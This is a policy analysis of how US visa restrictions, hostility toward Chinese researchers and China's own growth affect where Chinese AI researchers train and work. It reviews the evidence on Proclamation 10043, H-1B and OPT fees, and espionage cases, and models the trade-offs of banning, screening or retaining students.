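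Yao Shunyu followed a similar route a few years later. He studied at Tsinghua in a special computer science programme founded by Andrew Yao (no relation), who had returned to China from a professorship at Princeton in 2004. Yao Shunyu then took a doctorate at Princeton, where he was the lead author of *ReAct* (2022). *ReAct* had a language model alternate between reasoning and actions such as looking something up, as most AI agents now do. He worked on agents at OpenAI before becoming Tencent's chief AI scientist.

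Tencent rebuilt Hunyuan's infrastructure in February 2026, a few months after hiring Yao. Lau told investors that the team had started again from nothing and joined China's top group in under a year. This is Tencent's description of its own product. The company was also spending heavily on compute, so the improvement can't be credited to Yao alone.

These careers do not prove that Chinese labs need leaders trained abroad. Yang and Yao were outstanding students before they left, and might have done nearly as well with Chinese doctorates. Returnees who led unsuccessful projects also attract less attention. Liang and Tang are strong counterexamples, since both earned all their degrees in China and founded labs whose models trail the American frontier by only six to eight months in US government tests.

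A Chinese lab can therefore become one of the country's leading labs without a leader trained abroad. The industry still benefits from returnees, who bring knowledge of how American labs work and pass it on to colleagues and students. It may need only a few, since just ten of the 100 researchers Sheehan and Zhuang followed moved to China, but they included Yang.

### Recruiting researchers from other countries

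China has also tried to attract scientists with no previous ties to the country. In October 2025 it introduced the K visa for young science and technology graduates, who can apply without an invitation from a Chinese employer. It has offered foreign researchers large grants, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026).

Few foreign researchers have moved to China so far. About 3% of the NeurIPS authors working in China in 2025, or roughly 300 people, had taken their first degree outside China. That figure overstates foreign recruitment, because it includes Chinese citizens who returned after taking their first degree abroad.

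These figures provide little evidence about the new visa's effect, since researchers submitted their papers to the 2025 conference five months before the visa existed. A visa also doesn't raise the lower salaries that Chinese labs pay junior researchers or ease the labs' shortage of chips. A foreign scientist who wants to run large experiments can usually get more compute at an American company, so the chip controls probably make it harder for China to recruit, too.

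## Measured effects of US visa restrictions on Chinese students

China recruits few foreign researchers, so its AI workforce depends much more on how many of its own graduates leave. The Carnegie Endowment attributes the growing share who stay to both better job prospects in China and stricter American visa rules, but did not test either explanation. Studies of earlier years found that American policy and hostility deterred some Chinese students, but the effects are too small to explain most of that increase.

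### Rules aimed at Chinese students

The main rule is Proclamation 10043, which President Trump signed on 29 May 2020. It bars some Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering the United States on student (F) or exchange (J) visas, according to guidance from the University of Massachusetts (2020). It applies to those who have studied at, worked for, done research for or received money from an organisation that supports China's "military-civil fusion" strategy, which puts civilian research to military use. Undergraduates are exempt.

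The government has not published a list of these organisations. Lawyers and universities generally assume they include the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities with close military ties. Two of the seven, Beihang University and the Harbin Institute of Technology, have large computer science departments. Peking University and Tsinghua are not in the group, so the proclamation probably has little effect on most of their graduates.

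President Biden kept the proclamation. Boston University's *Presidential Proclamation Bans Entry to the US* (2021, updated August 2024) describes it as still in effect, and the Carnegie Endowment cited it as a current obstacle in September 2026.

On 28 May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced a much broader policy, under which the government would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with Communist Party connections and those in "critical fields", which he did not define. Two weeks later, as part of a trade truce with Beijing, Trump said Chinese students were welcome. In August he spoke of admitting 600,000 of them, which the White House explained as two years' worth of visas under existing policy. None of these statements changed the regulations, but a student choosing a doctoral programme that summer had little idea what the policy would be a year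 later.

### Rules on staying and working after a degree

Other rules apply to all nationalities and affect whether a foreign student can finish a degree and take a job in the US. Graduates can work for a year on a student visa under Optional Practical Training (OPT), and for two more years if their degree is in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM). The usual next step is the H-1B, a work visa for specialised jobs, which companies can normally get only through an annual lottery.

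The Department of Homeland Security's *Optional Practical Training Fees* (2026), a rule proposed in October, would charge $70,000 for a student's first period of OPT and $30,000 for any later one. The fees for a computer scientist who used all three years would total $100,000. Ma and Hollingsworth (2026), in *Trump administration proposes a $70,000 fee for international students to work*, report that universities would have to pay. A leading AI lab could easily reimburse the universities, since it pays junior scientists around $350,000 a year, but a small company might not.

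In September 2025, Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visa applications. A federal judge struck it down on 8 June 2026, ruling that the government had exceeded its authority (ABC News, *Federal judge blocks Trump's $100,000 H-1B visa fee*, 2026). An appeals court refused to revive the fee in July (Chowdhury, *Trump administration loses appeal over $100,000 H-1B visa fee*, 2026). Trump still extended the order in September 2026 (Pavithran, *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee order*, 2026), and a second judge blocked the fee later that month.

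This fee was a limited obstacle for Chinese graduates of American universities, because government guidance from October 2025 exempted employers from paying it for students who switched to an H-1B without leaving the country.

In August the department proposed a permanent replacement fee of $103,265 for new H-1B visas (Stan, 2026, *Trump wants a $103,265 fee on new H-1B visas*). The fee would apply to petitions that count towards the annual H-1B limit (Xinhua, 2026, *U.S. gov't proposes 70,000-USD fees for int'l student work program*). Universities are exempt from that limit, so the fee would fall mainly on companies.

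A third measure, a rule published in July 2026, would have admitted foreign students for at most four years, after which they would have had to apply for an extension (Xinhua, *U.S. judge blocks new stay limits for foreign students, journalists*, 2026). They can currently stay for as long as their course lasts. The rule would have affected doctoral students most, because an American doctorate usually takes five years or more. A judge postponed it in September and struck it down on 16 November, calling it "arbitrary and capricious" (Rahman, *Judge Strikes Down Trump's New Visa Limit on Foreign Students*, 2026).

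| Measure | Whom it affects | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Proclamation 10043 | Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to military-civil fusion | In force since June 2020, with no reported repeal |
| Visa revocations announced in May 2025 | Chinese students with party ties or in "critical fields" | Trump has since welcomed Chinese students |
| $100,000 H-1B fee | Employers of new foreign workers | Extended by Trump, blocked by two judges |
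| $103,265 H-1B fee | Mainly companies | Proposed |
| Four-year limit on stays | All foreign students | Struck down |
| OPT fees of $70,000 and $30,000 | Universities, for each student who works | Proposed |

Most of the measures announced since 2025 are therefore not in effect. They may still influence students, who choose where to study years before they apply for a work visa. In a survey of 809 American universities and colleges in autumn 2026, 95% said students would probably consider other countries if the government limited OPT, according to The Korea Times' *New international student enrollments in US plunge 15%* (2026).

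### Chinese student numbers since 2019

The Institute of International Education (IIE) counts foreign students each year in its Open Doors report. The total includes graduates working under OPT, so it can stay high for some time after new arrivals start to fall. IIE's *U.S. Colleges and Universities Host 1.1M International Students* (2026) gives the latest figures. *中国赴美留学少了一半，全球首次大降温，最新门户开放报告数据惊人* (2026), an analysis of the same survey on the Chinese site Huxiu (虎嗅网), gives the long-term changes.

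| Chinese students in the United States | 2025/26 | Change in one year | Change since peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate students | 114,043 | −5% | −17% |
| Undergraduates | 74,594 | −5% | −50% |
| Graduates working under OPT | 61,545 | −1% | Not given |
| Total, including non-degree students | 254,458 | −4% | −32% |

The number of Chinese undergraduates halved, which accounts for more than 60% of the total decline. Proclamation 10043 does not apply to undergraduates, so something else must have caused most of the decline. Cost is one possible cause. About 82% of foreign undergraduates of all nationalities pay mainly with their own or their family's money, compared with 54% of graduate students, so a strong dollar hurts undergraduates more.

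Graduate students matter more to AI research than undergraduates, and their numbers have fallen less. About 23% of all Chinese students in the United States, or some 59,000 people, study mathematics or computing, up from 11% in 2012/13.

Since the 2025 measures began, the number of Chinese graduate students has fallen by a smaller percentage than the number from India, but the number from the rest of the world has risen slightly. In 2025/26, the number of graduate students fell by 5% for China and 34% for India, and rose by about 1% for all other countries combined. The drop in Indian students accounted for nearly all of the 13% overall decline in foreign graduate students. The number of foreign doctoral students increased by 3%, but IIE's summary does not give a separate figure for those from China.

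In the autumn 2026 survey, the numbers of new foreign students and graduate students each fell 15%. Universities blamed visa applications, travel restrictions, cost and students' preference for other countries. These results are preliminary and include no separate figures for Chinese students.

### Refusals under Proclamation 10043

The State Department does not regularly publish student visa refusals by nationality, so the evidence on Proclamation 10043 is patchy. CSET's *Assessing Chinese Reactions to New U.S. Visa Policies* cites press estimates from June 2020 that it might affect 3,000 to 5,000 people. The immigration law firm Law and Border writes that officials had revoked about 1,000 visas by autumn 2020. The PIE News, which covers international education, cites a Forbes report that consular officers refused 1,964 Chinese applicants under the proclamation in 2021.

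If visa officers refused about 2,000 Chinese graduate applicants every year, and each would otherwise have spent three years at an American university, enrolment would be about 6,000 lower at any one time. Chinese graduate enrolment is roughly 23,000 below its peak, so refusals would explain about a quarter of the fall. That share is too high because some of these applicants would not have come anyway, but it also excludes people who never applied because they expected a refusal.

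The rule can also affect students who are already in the United States. The PIE News describes a doctoral student who visited her family in China, could not get a visa to return and had to continue her course remotely. At Boston University, a few graduate students reported refusals while many others continued to get visas.

### How many doctoral graduates stay

Sheehan and Zhuang's historical stay rate of about 90% for Chinese doctoral students matches the result of *The Long-Term Stay Rates of International STEM PhD Graduates* (2022), by Jack Corrigan, James Dunham and Remco Zwetsloot. They found that among foreign graduates who earned STEM doctorates at American universities between 2000 and 2015, 90% of those from China still lived in the United States in February 2017, compared with 77% overall.

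That figure combines people who had finished their doctorates 16 years earlier with people barely into their first job, some of whom may have left the US since. It also predates the proclamation and the rise of China's AI labs. The closest recent figure for AI is that 87 of 100 Chinese-origin researchers at US institutions in 2019 were still at one six years later, though not all of them had American doctorates.

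The United States could end up with fewer Chinese researchers if fewer Chinese students started doctorates there each year, even if a high share of them stayed after graduating.

### Where Chinese trainees went after 2016

*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) provides the best causal evidence on whether Chinese students come to the US and whether they stay. It uses CVs that researchers posted on ORCID, which show where people studied even if they had not yet published anything. The study compares ethnically Chinese STEM trainees with other trainees, with ethnicity inferred from names, before and after US-China relations worsened in 2016.

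This design, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the group of interest. Suppose the share of ethnically Chinese trainees who chose an American doctorate fell from 40% to 33%, while the share among other trainees fell from 40% to 39%. The estimated effect would be a drop of six percentage points, or 15% of the original 40%.

Flynn and colleagues found that ethnically Chinese students became 15% less likely to attend an American doctoral programme between 2016 and 2019. Those who did attend became 4% less likely to stay in the US after graduating. A 4% reduction in the historical stay rate of 90% gives 86%, which is close to the 87 of 100 AI researchers who stayed, but that sample is too small to confirm the effect.

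The comparison group doesn't account for improvements in Chinese universities during those years, which would have kept Chinese students at home without affecting many others. But better universities in China would not explain why the students who turned away from the United States became more likely to go to another English-speaking country, or why the effect also appeared among ethnically Chinese students who were not from China. Flynn and colleagues therefore attribute much of the effect to anti-Chinese sentiment.

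No policy in those years explicitly banned ethnically Chinese trainees, and the study ends before Proclamation 10043. It therefore measures the effect of a hostile atmosphere more than the effect of visa refusals, though Sheehan and Zhuang note that from 2018 Chinese applicants faced long delays in renewing visas. The study covers all STEM fields, and its main results do not separate out AI researchers.

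The tensions also affected ethnically Chinese scientists already working in the United States. After 2016, they published 2–6% less than similar colleagues, and the rate at which they stopped publishing rose by 7%. The second measure would be hard to interpret in AI, where a researcher who stops publishing may have joined a lab that keeps its work secret.

Scientists in China cited American work less often. Flynn and colleagues compared scientists in China who had relied heavily on American research with others who had relied on British research, and found no significant difference in how much the two groups published afterwards.

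### Departures after the China Initiative

In November 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage. Under it, the department prosecuted academics, many for failing to disclose Chinese funding or positions. Several cases collapsed, and the department ended the programme in February 2022.

*Caught in the Crossfire* (Yu Xie and colleagues, 2023) used the affiliations on scientific papers to track scientists of Chinese descent who left the United States. Departures rose by 75% after the China Initiative began, and about two-thirds of those who left went to China. In a survey of 1,304 Chinese-origin academics at American universities, 72% did not feel safe as researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country.

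The stay rate can still be high after a 75% rise in departures, because few people were leaving to begin with. If 1% of a group leaves each year, 6% will have left after six years. At 1.75% a year, 10% will have left.

This study is weaker evidence of cause than the one by Flynn and colleagues because it compares the same population before and after 2018, and the later period includes the pandemic and rapid growth in Chinese research funding and jobs. The data include computer scientists, but the 75% figure covers all fields. Tracking people through affiliations can also confuse researchers who share a name, a problem that affects the DeepSeek studies too.

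Survey evidence makes fear a plausible cause. Flynn and colleagues cite a different survey, from 2021, in which 50.7% of ethnically Chinese scientists reported considerable fear of surveillance by the US government, compared with 11.7% of other scientists. But Xie and colleagues' respondents were still in the United States, and many more people think about leaving than actually leave.

### Jobs that moved abroad

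Visa limits can also lead American companies to hire similar workers abroad. Britta Glennon, a co-author of the study of trainees, examined this in *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (2024). The annual limit on new H-1Bs fell from 195,000 to 65,000 in fiscal year 2004. Glennon compared American multinationals that had depended heavily on these visas with others that had not. She also used later visa lotteries, which randomly determined how many workers each company could bring in.

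Companies that lost more visas hired more people at their foreign offices, especially in China, India and Canada. Glennon estimated that they added about 0.4 jobs abroad for each visa refused, and the most international companies added 0.9. This is the most convincing of the three designs because the lottery results don't depend on how attractive China is as a place to work.

The data predate the current AI industry and do not identify AI researchers. The result still affects how to read the conference counts. If Microsoft employs an engineer in Beijing because she could not get an American visa, she counts as working in China, although an American company benefits from her work. American AI labs may be less able to hire this way today, because several of them do not operate in China.

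### Can visa limits explain why more researchers stay in China?

The share of Chinese-origin NeurIPS authors who work in China rose from 37% in 2019 to 57% in 2022 and 69% in 2025. Authors submitted papers for the 2025 conference in mid-May, before Rubio's announcement, the H-1B fee and the other recent measures, so these measures could not have affected where they trained.

Proclamation 10043 is also too recent to explain much of the first and larger increase. A student it kept out in autumn 2020 would have been less than two years into a doctorate when submissions closed for the 2022 conference.

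Visa refusals were too few to explain more than a small part of the second increase. If the share had remained at 57%, about 1,750 more Chinese-origin authors would have been working abroad in 2025. If officers refused as many people each year as in 2021, and a quarter of them were in mathematics and computing, about 2,000 people in those fields were refused over four years. Nearly nine-tenths of them would have had to become NeurIPS authors by 2025 to account for the whole gap. Even if half of all refusals were in these fields, more than four in ten would have had to do so. Both proportions are implausibly high, because most computer science students never publish at the conference.

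Deterrence could have had a larger effect. In 2022, 43% of Chinese-origin authors worked abroad. If all of them had been in the United States, and 15% had stayed in China instead, the share in China would have risen by about six points, half the actual increase. The real effect of a 15% reduction would be smaller because some of these authors were in other countries. Flynn and colleagues also found that students who avoided the United States often went to another English-speaking country. But students may have become warier since 2019, and no comparable study covers the period since then.

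Chinese-origin researchers made up 27% of NeurIPS authors at US institutions in 2019, and the Carnegie Endowment reports that their share of authors working in the United States rose by four percentage points between 2022 and 2025. If visa limits had been the main cause, one might have expected this share to shrink. Still, it would probably have risen further without any obstacles, given how quickly their share of all authors grew.

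The other possible causes fit some of the evidence too.

| Possible cause | What fits | What does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Visa refusals | They affect new arrivals and leave most established researchers in place | Too few refusals, and too late for the first increase |
| Fear and hostility | Fewer ethnically Chinese students chose American doctorates after 2016 | Many went to other English-speaking countries |
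| The pandemic | Both governments restricted travel in 2020, and flights were still below 30% of earlier levels in late 2025 | The share in China continued to rise after the country reopened |
| Better jobs in China | Researchers can now work on leading models there | 87 of 100 researchers already in the United States stayed |
| Growth of Chinese AI research | Authors in China roughly tripled in three years | It does not explain why individuals who once would have left now stay |

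The objections to the pandemic and better jobs as explanations are not very strong. A student who could not travel in 2020 and began a doctorate in China would have been finishing it in 2025, so the pandemic could still be raising the share of researchers trained in China. Better jobs in China may matter much more to a new graduate in Beijing than to a professor in California with a permanent post and children at school.

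The growth of Chinese AI research can raise the share even if nobody changes their mind about leaving. Between 2003 and 2015, about 3.6 of every 100 additional college graduates in China went to graduate school in the United States, according to SCCEI's *How China's College Boom Expanded Graduate Programs, Enrollment, and Employment for Americans*. The proportion is certainly higher among the best AI students. But when Chinese universities open new programmes and train more people to publish at leading conferences, many of those people would have stayed under any visa policy.

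In rough totals for the whole conference, the number of Chinese-origin authors working abroad rose from about 2,500 in 2022 to 4,500 in 2025, while the number in China roughly tripled. The share in China increased mainly because research grew faster there than abroad. Visa limits and fear probably slowed the growth abroad, but no one knows by how much.

No causal study of Proclamation 10043 itself appears to have been published. A good one could compare computer science graduates of the Seven Sons with graduates of similar Chinese universities that lack military ties, before and after June 2020. Both groups faced the same pandemic and Chinese job market, so a larger fall in American doctorates among Seven Sons graduates would be good evidence of the proclamation's effect. The measures announced since 2025 will take longer to assess, because students who started a doctorate in autumn 2026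 are unlikely to publish much before 2028.

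## The security case for student visa restrictions and its costs

Keeping a Chinese student out benefits the US only if that student would otherwise have helped China more than the US. Supporters of restrictions point to the skills students take home, their links to Chinese military research, and thefts of American technology. Opponents reply that most elite Chinese researchers who came to the US have stayed. If students stay at the same rate as past doctoral graduates, admitting them benefits the US unless American training makes those who return many times more useful to China. The security case is stronger for restricting small, high-risk groups than for restricting Chinese students in general.

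### Skills that chip controls cannot recall

The United States cannot take back what a graduate has learned, and she can teach it to a whole laboratory. Chips are easier to control because the United States can stop selling them, and the ones China already has lose value as newer ones come out.

The fullest statement of this argument is *From Ph.D. to PLA*, a September 2025 report by the House Select Committee on China. The committee cites the precedent of a 1950 agreement under which China sent tens of thousands of students, scientists and technicians to the Soviet Union. Many of them later became core contributors to China's nuclear and satellite programme. By the early 1960s the two countries had fallen out, so the Soviet Union had helped to train a rival's weapons scientists.

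Universities often defend their research as open, meaning they intend to publish it. The committee replies that people in a laboratory also see raw data, prototypes and unpublished discoveries, and learn early where a field is heading. This is plausible for AI, where much of a researcher's skill lies in knowing which experiments are worth running. But the committee gives no figures for how many returnees went on to military work.

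The best-known AI example is Moonshot's founder, who earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon before starting a leading Chinese lab. The Hoover Institution describes DeepSeek's authors with US affiliations as "carrying methods and credentials built inside the U.S. research system". Hoover does not identify the methods, and errors in the underlying database make the number of these authors uncertain.

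### Military-linked universities and state funding

The committee asked six American universities, including Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Purdue, which institutions their Chinese students had previously attended. All six had students who had graduated from Beihang, the Beijing Institute of Technology and the Harbin Institute of Technology, which belong to the Seven Sons of National Defence. The committee concluded that the Biden administration had failed to enforce Proclamation 10043, the 2020 ban on graduate students with military links.

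That conclusion is too strong. The lists show which Chinese universities the students came from but not how many came from each, so a single Beihang graduate is enough to put Beihang on a list. Some of the students may have arrived before the ban. Consular officers also refused nearly 2,000 applicants under it in 2021, so the administration enforced it at least in part.

The committee also wants to refuse visas to people from 58 universities that a Chinese defence agency, SASTIND, helps to run. Some of these universities do substantial military work. Zhejiang University, for example, has several defence laboratories and has done cybersecurity research funded by China's Ministry of State Security. But the 58 also include Tsinghua, Peking University and Shanghai Jiao Tong, which do much of China's civilian AI research. A degree from one of the 58 is therefore weak evidence that a particular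 student has worked for the military.

There is even less evidence on Chinese state funding. The committee recommends barring students with grants from the China Scholarship Council, a government body, but does not count them, and its funding figures are for American money. At one university, 402 of 1,139 Chinese graduate staff were paid from federal grants or contracts. The committee describes all of them as doing "sensitive research", but federal funding means only that the US government chose to pay for the work.

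### How many theft cases involved students

The FBI (2024) warns that China uses some students, mostly postgraduates and postdoctoral researchers in science and engineering, to collect American technology, sometimes without the students' knowledge. In January 2022 the FBI's director said it had over 2,000 investigations into Chinese attempts to steal information and technology, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2025). Those investigations cover every kind of suspect, not only students, and many investigations never lead to charges.

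Linwei Ding's case is the clearest one involving AI. He joined Google in 2019 and, according to prosecutors, began stealing files in 2022, while a Chinese start-up was trying to recruit him. The files described the hardware and software that Google uses to train large models, including designs for its own chips. Such information could help a Chinese company make up for chips it cannot buy.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports that he was sentenced to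 one year minus a day. Ding is appealing.

Other AI cases mostly concern chip smuggling. The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested* names four people charged in November 2025, including a 45-year-old on a student visa. CyberScoop covers a guilty plea in a second case, and the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes a third. Heidt's *Foreign Researchers Accused of Hiding Links to Chinese Military* describes an older case, in which prosecutors accused an AI graduate student at Indiana University of lying about his military ties.

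| Case | Defendants | Students among them | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google trade secrets | One Google engineer | None | Guilty of theft; appealing |
| Nvidia chips sent through Malaysia and Thailand | Two US citizens, two Chinese nationals | One, on a student visa | Charged in 2025 |
| Second chip case | A naturalised US citizen in Texas | None | Pleaded guilty |
| Chips meant for shipment through Thailand | Two US citizens, one Chinese national | None reported | Charged |
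| Military ties, Indiana University | One Chinese national | One | Charged in 2020; prosecutors dropped the case in 2021 |

Two of the ten people in the table were students or held student visas, and neither was charged with stealing AI technology. In a case outside AI, American authorities accused three Chinese nationals, including a doctoral student, of smuggling biological samples in June 2025, according to FDD's *U.S. Accuses Academics of Smuggling Biological Agents, Lab Samples* (2025).

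A count of people who broke the law while they were students leaves out those who stole trade secrets after graduating. ITIF's *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025) describes three Chinese graduates of the University of Southern California who went to work for American chip companies in 2006. They soon began planning a factory in China for filters used in wireless devices. Two of them took trade secrets from their employers and set up a joint venture with Tianjin University. One, Hao Zhang, had suggested to a Tianjin official that he stay in the United States long enough to "master the technology". A court convicted him in 2020. Refusing the three men student visas might have prevented the theft, but they made their plan after graduating, so a visa officer could not have discovered it when they applied.

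Prosecutions of academics under the China Initiative are weaker evidence of theft. Law360's *'Overheated'* found that prosecutors charged most of these academics over paperwork or alleged false statements, and that more cases ended in dismissal than in conviction. Rowe, in the *William & Mary Law Review*, found that almost all the professors she studied were convicted of something, but none was charged with economic espionage.

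Larger databases do not show how often students are involved. Probe International's *Inside the PRC Intelligence Machine Working on U.S. Soil* (2025) reports that Nicholas Eftimiades, a former CIA analyst, has documented 855 Chinese espionage cases. China's Ministry of State Security was behind half of them and its military behind almost 30%, but either could have used students. The Cato Institute's *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* identifies 1,485 people who spied in the United States between 1990 and 2019, including 184 born in China. Universities were the victims in only 0.3% of cases, though a student can also spy on a company or the government.

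### What the United States loses by refusing students

The United States loses most when it refuses a visa to a student who would have stayed. Of the 100 AI researchers Sheehan and Zhuang followed, 87 stayed. More than half of those in industry worked for seven of the largest American technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, and three of the 87 founded American start-ups. Those who became professors train American students as well as foreign ones.

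American AI research has depended heavily on people with a first degree from China. In 2019, they made up 27% of leading researchers at US institutions, compared with 31% who had a first degree from the United States. American universities and companies could not quickly replace a group that large.

A student refused a visa may also strengthen a Chinese lab. Nobody appears to have tracked where refused applicants went. Some probably chose other English-speaking countries, as many students did after 2016, but staying in China is a better option than it was ten years ago.

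### The trade-off for each student

A simple model combines these effects. It uses five quantities:

- *s* is the stay rate, the chance that an admitted student remains in the United States.
- *v* is the value to the United States of someone who stays.
- *h* is the value to China of someone who never leaves.
- *p* is the extra value to China that American training gives a returnee.
- *e* is the expected security loss from admitting the student.

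The model treats a gain to China as an equal loss to the United States. If the United States refuses the student, it loses h. If it admits her, it gains v with probability s, loses h + p with probability 1 − s, and loses e either way. Admission is therefore the better choice when:

sv − (1 − s)(h + p) − e > −h

which simplifies to:

s(v + h) > (1 − s)p + e

Each student who stays counts twice, because the United States gains a researcher and China loses one. If v and h are both 1 and there is no security loss, admission favours the United States as long as p is below 2s/(1 − s).

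| Stay rate | Whom it describes | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Chinese science and engineering doctoral graduates, 2000–2015 | 18 |
| 87% | Chinese-origin AI researchers at US institutions in 2019 | 13.4 |
| 79% | The same AI researchers, at the bottom of the margin of error | 7.5 |
| 50% | Hypothetical | 2 |
| 30% | Hypothetical | 0.86 |

At a stay rate of 90%, refusing students makes sense only if American training makes each returnee worth more to China than 19 people who never left. At 30%, the threshold falls to about 1.86 people. If training doubles a returnee's value to China, admitting students is worthwhile only if more than one-third stay.

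Nobody has measured p, and individuals could differ widely from the average. Sheehan and Zhuang's results suggest how large those differences would have to be for refusal to be the better policy. If the United States had refused all 100 researchers, China would have had all of them, assuming none went elsewhere. Instead the United States kept 87, and ten returned to China with American training. Refusal would have been better only if that training had added the equivalent of more than 177 researchers to those ten people. If it doubled the value of nine of them, the tenth would have to have gained the equivalent of more than 168. The founder of a leading lab might conceivably have gained that much, but only if he could not have founded it without going abroad. Some of the 87 who stayed in the United States were probably exceptional too.

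The result also depends on where refused students go. If only half of them work in China, the break-even p at a 90% stay rate falls from 18 to 13, so admission still looks like a good choice. At a 30% stay rate, it falls from 0.86 to 0.14, so even a small benefit from American training would justify refusal.

Chip controls weaken the case for restricting student visas if researchers can't easily replace compute. An additional researcher is then worth less to a lab short of chips, so the controls reduce both h and p. Suppose the stay rate is 30% and p is 1, so that refusal is slightly better. If the controls halve both h and p, the left side of the inequality is 0.45 and the right side is 0.35, and admission becomes better.

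### Which stay rate to use

The observed rates of 90% and 87% describe people who had come to the United States by 2019, so they are not forecasts for students who start a doctorate in 2027. The 87% also excludes anyone who had already gone home by 2019.

Some groups probably have much lower stay rates. For example, the China Scholarship Council usually requires its students to return to China for two years, so the case for refusing them visas is stronger. Stay rates also fall over time. Someone who works at Google for eight years and then joins ByteDance benefits both countries, but the model counts only the country where she ends up.

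DeepSeek's author lists cannot be used to estimate the stay rate, s, because a sample drawn from a Chinese lab leaves out nearly all the graduates who stayed to work for American employers. Of the mobile authors on those lists, 70.3% ended up in China. Misreading that figure as a stay rate of about 30% would lead to the conclusion that the United States should refuse students even if American training only doubled a returnee's value.

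### How large the security loss could be

According to Alex Nowrasteh, the chance that a person born in China was an identified spy was about 1 in 404,000 a year in Cato's data. That figure is too low for AI researchers, who have more access to valuable secrets than most people, and it leaves out spies who were never caught. The data also end in 2019. If the true risk for an AI researcher were 100 times as high, it would be about 1 in 400 over ten years.

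With a stay rate of 90% and p equal to 1, admission is better until e reaches 1.7. To reach that threshold at odds of 1 in 400, the average spy would have to do as much damage as the loss of nearly 700 researchers, about twice the number of people listed at Moonshot.

A single theft could still be extremely damaging. Cato describes a study of East German industrial espionage by Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson, who estimated that East Germany's productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower without the spying. A few high-quality pieces of information accounted for most of the benefit. East German industry eventually became too backward to use what its spies found, but Chinese AI labs are only months behind and could use much more of any information they stole.

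The most valuable AI secrets, such as the weights of unreleased models, are inside companies, and universities have few of them. Tighter security at the leading labs would therefore reduce the largest losses without turning away students. It would also protect against spies born outside China. Nowrasteh found that 24% of those who spied for China were born in the United States.

### Comparing a ban, screening and retention

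The most sweeping proposal, the Secure Campus Act introduced by Senators Tom Cotton and Marsha Blackburn, would have barred Chinese citizens from graduate study in science and engineering. The House Select Committee prefers to screen applicants by institution, funding and field. Sheehan and Zhuang want more research grants and more certainty about visas.

To compare these approaches, suppose 1,000 students apply for American doctorates. 950 are ordinary applicants with a stay rate of 90%, a p of 1 and no security loss. The other 50 are high-risk, with a stay rate of 30% and a p of 2. The table shows each approach's total benefit to the United States, compared with refusing everyone, for a small and a large security loss per high-risk student. Benefits are measured in units of one researcher who stays.

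| Policy | Benefit if e is 0.5 | Benefit if e is 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 0 |
| Admit everyone | 1,550 | 575 |
| Refuse the 50 high-risk students and 50 others | 1,530 | 1,530 |
| Refuse the 50 high-risk students and 450 others | 850 | 850 |
| Admit everyone and raise the ordinary stay rate to 95% | 1,693 | 718 |

These inputs are only illustrative. Under them, if the security loss is small, raising the stay rate does the most good, and even a fairly accurate screen is slightly worse than admitting everyone. If the loss is large, an accurate screen is clearly best. A ban is worst in both cases because it gives up hundreds of researchers who would have stayed.

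Screening therefore has to be precise. The Seven Sons are a reasonable starting point because military research is central to their work. Extending the rule to all 58 universities would exclude graduates of China's best AI departments, so for AI it would come close to a ban. It would have excluded Moonshot's founder, a Tsinghua graduate, whom a rule limited to the Seven Sons would have admitted.

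Screening by field has a similar problem. The committee lists AI among the fields that need extra scrutiny, but an AI student's skills would be useful to China if she returned and to the United States if she stayed. Her field alone is a poor predictor of whether she will stay. Officials could instead review each applicant's funding, previous research and employers, but this would take longer, and some good students would go elsewhere while they waited.

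The committee's recommendation to limit work after graduation under Optional Practical Training for Chinese students in sensitive fields could make the problem worse. Such limits could reduce theft from companies, which is where Ding and Zhang took secrets, but they would also send home people whom American universities had just trained. If the limits cut the stay rate from 90% to 30%, with p at 1, the United States would lose 1.8 units per student, more than it could plausibly gain from lower security losses.

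Raising the stay rate avoids this problem, but a rate of 90% leaves little room for improvement. There is more room if the rate has fallen for recent students. Stanford HAI also recommends better science and engineering education for Americans, which would reduce the country's dependence on foreign students but would take years to affect AI labs.

Visa rules do not cover research that Americans do with partners in China. *New Investigative Report Uncovers Billions in Taxpayer Money* (2025), from the House Select Committee on China, reports over 1,400 publications from Pentagon-funded projects with Chinese partners, about 800 of which involved Chinese defence organisations. Funding agencies and universities can restrict such projects directly. Purdue has banned funding from countries the United States considers adversaries, and the University of Illinois decided to close its joint engineering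 institute with Zhejiang University.

### Researchers who never apply

Students who earn doctorates in Beijing and join labs in Hangzhou never apply for American visas, so neither a ban nor screening affects them. Raising the stay rate does not affect them either, because it applies only to people who have already come to the United States. Better jobs and more reliable visas might persuade some students like them to apply, but many would still prefer to stay near their families or work in their own language.

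A broad ban would probably make this group larger, because some of the students it turned away would take their doctorates in China.
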